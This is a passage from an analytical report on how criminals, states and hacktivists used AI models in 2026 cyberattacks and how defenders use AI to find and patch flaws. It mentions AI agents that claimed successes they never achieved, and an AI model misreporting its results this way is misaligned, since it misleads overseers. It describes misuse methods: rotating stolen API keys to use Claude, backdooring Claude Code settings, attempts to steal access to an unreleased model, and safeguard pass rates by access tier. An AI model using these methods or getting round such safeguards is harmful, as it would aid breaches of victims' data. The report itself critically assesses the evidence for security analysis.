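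North Korea's hackers are also hard to categorize, because they steal money for the state. In 2026 a suspected North Korean group used AI-generated portraits for fake recruiters who approached staff at cryptocurrency companies. Once inside a company, the group altered the settings of Claude Code so that opening it would also install a backdoor.

### Hacktivists

In one well-documented hacktivist case, from the spring of 2026, a French-speaking person known as GTG-50029 used Claude to attack European political parties, think tanks, media outlets and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14.

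The attacker used the model for free through other people's API keys. A program searched public software packages for keys that their owners had left in by mistake, and switched between the working ones so that the attacker's traffic mixed with the owners'. The campaign ran for a month. Claude helped write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and the exploit succeeded against at least four victims. The attacker also took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

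The attacker then built a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, and put it on the dark web. Visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Exposing people rather than making money is a hacktivist's aim, and it takes a lot of tedious data work, which a model does well. Claude is much less useful to someone who only wants to knock a website offline.

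One case is not enough to support Anthropic's conclusion that AI turns low-level hacktivists into "advanced persistent threats", a term security firms usually keep for state groups. A person who writes a custom scanner, recognises a new flaw and assembles a search engine may already have been a good programmer. Anthropic saw what this person did with Claude but could not see what they could have done without it.

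Attacks on infrastructure are weaker evidence of hacktivists using AI than they first appear, because states may carry them out under activist names. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and other businesses. Food worth tens of millions of euros spoiled, and at least 15 fires followed. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). Playtech's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice* (2026) reports that French investigators say the unit uses several activist names, including CyberAv3ngers and Cyber Isnaad Front. Iranian media dismissed the accusation.

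US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in these attacks. He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied it. The evidence in the French case consists of servers, a scanning service and traces of Persian, none of which indicates that the attackers used an AI model. Earlier, in October 2024, OpenAI said that accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT about industrial controllers and their default passwords. OpenAI judged that the answers gave them little they could not have found with ordinary tools. AI may have played a part in the French attacks, but attacking controllers that anyone can reach over the internet doesn't require it.

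TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026) mentions two more attacks, both in August, on a British power plant and on more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. Both were blamed on Iranian or Iran-linked hackers, but nobody has established that either involved AI. The only publicly documented case of serious AI use by an independent hacktivist involves one person in France or another French-speaking country.

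### Whether the expected order holds

The table puts the main cases in order of date. "Public" means a model that any customer could use, with its normal safeguards.

| When | Who | Kind of actor | Model and access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2024 | Five groups from four countries | State | OpenAI's public models | Research, translation, help with code |
| Summer 2025 | GTG-2002 | Criminal | Public Claude | Extorted at least 17 organisations |
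| September 2025 | GTG-1002 | State, according to Anthropic | Public Claude | Entered a few of about 30 targets |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | GTG-20006 | State (Russia) | Public Claude | Targeted over 20 organisations |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | ShinyHunters affiliates | Criminal | Public Claude, partly on stolen keys | Took data from thousands of organisations |
| Spring 2026 | GTG-50029 | Hacktivist | Public Claude on stolen keys | Entered at least 14 of 42 targets |
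| By May 2026 | Unnamed group | Criminal | Unknown; probably not Gemini | Built a zero-day exploit, stopped before mass use |
| October 2026 | Storm-0940 | State-aligned (China) | ARTEX; model not reported | At least 162 customer environments compromised |
| October 2026 | Shahid Kaveh | State, under hacktivist names | No evidence of AI | Sabotaged about 700 sites |
| By November 2026 | South Korean gang | Criminal | ARTEX; model not reported | Stole about 8.2 million records |

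In 2024, state groups were the first attackers reported to use AI models, partly because Microsoft already tracked them and knew what to look for. But the first known attacker to have a model do most of an intrusion was a criminal, a month or two before the state group GTG-1002. That gap is too small to mean much, because both dates depend on when Anthropic noticed the activity. A hacktivist was working in much the same way about half a year later.

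This is to be expected when a developer sells a tool to everyone on the same day. After that, the three groups differ mostly in what they want and what they can do with the results. Spies used Claude to read diplomats' mail, and criminals used it to find customer data they could sell back. Most hacktivists seem to want neither, which may explain their near absence better than any lack of access. Money matters less than it did for iPhone exploits, since attackers who can't pay for a model steal an access key.

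Anthropic goes further and argues that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes this as the end of the skill advantage that set state hackers apart. Anthropic's own cases only partly support this claim. The attackers all worked faster and on more victims at once, but they used familiar methods, and people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Skill also still affected how well the attackers hid. The Russian operator rebuilt its tools whenever a security product detected them, while one ShinyHunters affiliate left his own server address and passwords exposed.

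If the strongest hacking abilities exist only in versions of models for governments and vetted firms, some states could again have them before criminals, who will have to steal access or wait for an open model. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that used to rob hotel-booking platforms, has already tried to steal access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It broke into an AI company's testing system and took its API keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all of them failed.

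### How far to trust the threat reports

A developer can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic can read what an attacker typed into Claude, but it usually cannot track the stolen data afterwards, and it cannot see attackers who run DeepSeek on a rented server. Claude is prominent in the table partly because Anthropic publishes a lot and partly because attackers like Claude. When the FBI looked at attackers' own machines, it found mostly Chinese models.

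Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It has also studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This sample better reflects everyday misuse, although it too leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

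The most capable users may be missing from the known cases. Many of those cases came to light because attackers carelessly left a server exposed or a control panel unprotected, or did everything through an account the developer could read. A competent intelligence service would more likely run an open-weight model on its own machines, where neither the developer nor Google would see it.

Victim counts are especially open to doubt. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that the attackers tried to enter that many, and Huntress confirmed only 162. AI agents add further errors by reporting successes that did not happen. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems in October and could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved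 elsewhere.

The organisations that publish these reports have interests too. A frightening report can advertise a model's power and strengthen the case for restricting competitors' open models, and Bessent made his claim about Iran while the administration was considering such restrictions. Those interests don't make the reports false, and Anthropic's have become easier to check since the criticism of 2025. Its September report lists network addresses and names of malicious programs, and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks it attributes to GTG-20006 match a campaign that Microsoft described in July.

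Police and courts could provide evidence that the companies can't. The seven arrests in South Korea may be the most useful source so far, because investigators can examine the suspects' computers and find out which models they ran, what they paid, and how much the gang could do before it had ARTEX.

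## Whether defenders gain enough from the delay

The attackers in the known cases used public or open models, so defenders with Mythos Preview had a better tool than those attackers for part of 2026. But finding a flaw protects a machine only after someone confirms and reports the flaw, the software's maintainer writes and releases a patch, and the machine's owner installs it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

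### Where the work piles up

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with the 22 May figures reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates: flaws the model believes it has found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
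| Flaws that human reviewers confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches released | 97 | 629 |
| Patches installed on users' machines | Unknown | Unknown |

Six outside security firms check the candidates by hand. By November they had reviewed 6,376, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94% of those real. As many as 4,100 confirmed flaws had not yet gone to a maintainer by this route, partly because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the outside check.

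The maintainers have a longer queue. Between the two dates they received about 640 reports a month and released about 100 patches a month. At that pace, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take almost four years. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or repeat a known flaw, and Anthropic may miss patches released without an announcement. In May Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. But maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average presumably leaves out those not yet patched.

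Even the number of patches is in dispute. Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings, which marks only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats that as the true figure and complains that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, while the number of candidates rose by nearly 12,000. Over about the same period, the dashboard's count rose by 208 from the 421 reported in September by Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck also found 442 published flaw records that credit Anthropic, so the ledger is probably out of date and the dashboard's count closer to the truth. The mismatch still makes Anthropic's claims hard to check. The security writer Bruce Schneier had made the same complaint in May, when *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objected that the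 company released too little detail and that maintainers had patched almost nothing.

The opt-in scanner that Anthropic launched for open-source projects in October skips the outside check, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers, the people with the least time for it. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck. The outside firms' 94% is much higher partly because they count a bug as real even if the maintainer already knew of it or would never fix it. Claude also overrates severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

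### Companies that fix their own code

Glasswing's partners can move faster, since they control the code and pay people to fix it. By late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox version, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

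In October Anthropic reported a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Of these and another 5,500 from open-source scanning, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. The partner figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Nobody outside the scheme can verify this, and the total counts flaws rather than patches.

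OpenAI's largest published result has the same limit. In mid-October its agents listed 2,308 candidate flaws in the Linux kernel. Within 30 hours they had reproduced 1,724 flaws and written the 948 exploits credited to GPT-6 Cyber. The run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit. The 948 are exploits, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), although that headline presents them as repairs. The agents also draft patches, which security researchers review before reporting the flaws to Linux's maintainers. The automated work took little more than a day, but the maintainers then have to check the results and release the repairs.

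Some companies now pay for the later steps. Lightwell, a project that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started in June, has repaired over 400 flaws in Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Much of its work is adapting repairs to old versions that customers still run, because a bank, for example, may be unable to upgrade to the newest version without rewriting its own programs.

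### Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse

When many organisations scan the same code, they find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in November, up from two in September. Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, confirm findings and prioritise repairs. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, with the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) taking part (White House, 2026). A month later, CISA and the Treasury released software for screening and organising reports, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

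Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Companies also choose whether to share what they find. The law firm K&L Gates warned in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that Congress had authorised the main legal protections for such sharing only until 30 September. The security expert Alex Stamos objected that Congress had given this coordinating role to CISA, not the Treasury, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Trump administration had since weakened CISA and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators, whose trust Gold Eagle needs.

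The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun taking in flaws, but gave no numbers. There still seems to be no public count of the flaws it has handled or the patches that followed, so its effect on the backlog is unknown.

### Why patches wait to be installed

Administrators now have many more patches to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Administrators usually test patches first, because a faulty one can stop the systems it is supposed to protect. They can prioritize the most urgent patches. Hackaday reported in November that of roughly 95,000 flaws recorded in 2026, only about 200 had reached CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. But the list is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will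 use next, because it only includes those they have already used.

Some patches are hard to install completely. Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, became public on 17 November, and Oracle released a fix that afternoon. But many applications come with their own copy of Java, so an administrator has to find and replace every copy, and the usual scanners for vulnerable components miss this flaw, according to Hackaday.

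Industrial and medical equipment takes longest to patch. A factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and may allow that only once or twice a year. A hospital whose scanner runs an old version of Windows often has to wait for the scanner's manufacturer to test a Windows patch before installing it. Such machines can stay in use for 20 years, and by then the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. The owner can then only replace the device or keep it off the internet. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that in November the firewall maker SonicWall told customers to replace one older generation of its devices immediately.

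Two recent measures are meant to shorten the wait. Canonical, which maintains the Ubuntu version of Linux, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This saves time, but the customer takes on the risk of a bad patch. Shirudo, from OpenAI and Cisco, uses AI agents to write small programs that block attacks on a flaw until a patch is ready. The companies say it stopped attempts to exploit Java4Shell, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche*. Shirudo works inside the Linux kernel, so it cannot protect a medical scanner that runs Windows.

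### How quickly attackers act

Java4Shell shows how much attackers can learn from a patch. The flaw was in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as text. If the input had a short, malformed ending, the program calculated a negative length and wrote 64 bytes where at most two belonged. Anyone who compares the old and new decoders can see which calculation changed and work out what input would trigger the flaw. Models now do much of this comparison, as Google's discovery of exploit_agent showed.

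Security researchers have long waited before publishing the details of a flaw. Under the policy Anthropic follows, a finder publishes them 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to update before attackers learn how the flaw works. Users will have much less time if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the patch in minutes or hours.

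Attackers often begin even earlier. In March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, said that exploits came an average of seven days before patches, a figure probably based on attacks in 2025. This average can hide large differences. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual machines, for more than two months before a fix came out in November. Attackers were using a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, within about a week of its disclosure that month. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

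Attackers could also find flaws that are still waiting in a queue. OpenSSH's developers have seen several cases in which AI tools identified a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently, so they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them, so other researchers or the maintainers themselves had evidently found some of these first.

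### How much a head start removes

How much defenders can patch during a head start depends on its length and on how fast they patch. Suppose the number of unpatched systems halves every *h* months and defenders have *W* months before attackers get a comparable model. The share still unpatched when the head start ends is 2^(−W/h). If *h* is 2 and *W* is 4, the number halves twice, leaving 25% unpatched.

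The table uses the four- and seven-month lags measured for open-weight models, with two illustrative values of *h*.

| Months left for installing patches | How they arise | Unpatched if h = 2 | Unpatched if h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Seven-month lag, patches ready on the first day | 9% | 45% |
| 6 | The same, after a 30-day government review | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | Four-month lag, patches ready on the first day | 25% | 63% |
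| 3 | The same, after a 30-day government review | 35% | 71% |
| 1 | Four-month lag, after the review and two months of finding and fixing | 71% | 89% |

The review under Executive Order 14409 shortens the partners' lead by up to a month, unless it also delays the developers of open models. It could delay them if they rely on copying the new model's answers, but not if they improve their models independently. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities usually takes longer than the review, so the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the upper ones.

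There is no public measurement of *h* for the flaws found through Glasswing. As a rough comparison, Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited ones, which is close to *h* = 2. But about 8% were still open after a year, whereas the formula predicts 1%. The formula therefore underestimates how long the slowest owners take, and for a device that nobody can patch, *h* is infinite.

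Glasswing partners that got access later also had less time to use it. The first partners got Mythos Preview in April, nearly five months before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which can probably exploit known flaws about as well. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had less than three months. On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, its code-scanning product, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers who had waited for it had about a week before the GLM-5.3 release, although they could already scan their code with weaker public models.

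### Old flaws and new code

Supporters of early access point out that defenders can use even a short lead to remove old flaws permanently. Once everyone has patched the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, for example, no future model can use it. Anthropic also expects developers to run such models on new code before release, so fewer flaws reach users.

The Firefox case supports the first point but also shows its limits. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with help from Mythos Preview, but in November GPT-6 Cyber found another 81, all high-severity, that earlier AI testing had missed. Stronger models can find flaws that weaker ones miss, so defenders have to repeat the search with each generation. Programmers also use AI to write new code, and The Hacker News cites a finding that roughly 44% of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk. AI-written patches can introduce security risks too.

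VulnCheck doubts that the old flaws mattered much, since attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 it tracked. That could be because attackers never wanted most of them or because the patches came in time. Attackers use only a small fraction of all published flaws, so counting the flaws that defenders fixed exaggerates the number of attacks they prevented. But one flaw in widely used software can do enormous damage, as the one that EternalBlue exploited did, and nobody can tell in advance which flaw it will be.

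### Narrow and broad early access

Narrow access gives a few organisations the longest possible lead. Broad access reaches more software, but more accounts mean more chances for an attacker to get the same model early. The formula can compare the two approaches if we assume that access immediately produces a patch.

Suppose that half of all vulnerable systems depend on software from a few large partners, that *h* is 2, and that a narrow scheme gives those partners a four-month lead over attackers. A quarter of the systems in their half remain unpatched, and the whole other half remains exposed because nobody has searched it for flaws, so 62.5% of all vulnerable systems are still exposed. A broad scheme, which covers both halves, leaves fewer systems exposed if attackers take more than about 1.4 months to get a comparable model. If the large partners' software accounts for 90% of vulnerable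 systems, that threshold rises to 3.2 months. Starting with Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation therefore makes sense, but the case for stopping there weakens once they have searched their own code.

The example makes broad access look better than it is by assuming that every participant can write patches. Many open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Companies repairing their own code are in a better position. In the three weeks after Claude Security's first release, its users patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. That is more than three times the number of patches on Anthropic's open-source dashboard in November. For this kind of work, a weaker model may achieve more than a stronger one if many more companies can use it.

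A developer can also limit the risk of broad access by withholding the functions most useful for attack. Anthropic does this with Defense Access, the lowest tier of its Cyber Verification Program. In a test of 50 hacking tasks with Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for Defense Access users, according to The Hacker News. At the next tier, Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. Defense Access lets users analyse and confirm flaws, and many of them need that more than they need help with a full attack.

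Organisations outside every access tier depend on their suppliers and usually get protection last. AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, may help volunteer maintainers with their backlog, but it will not pay for a small water utility to replace pump controllers that nobody can patch.
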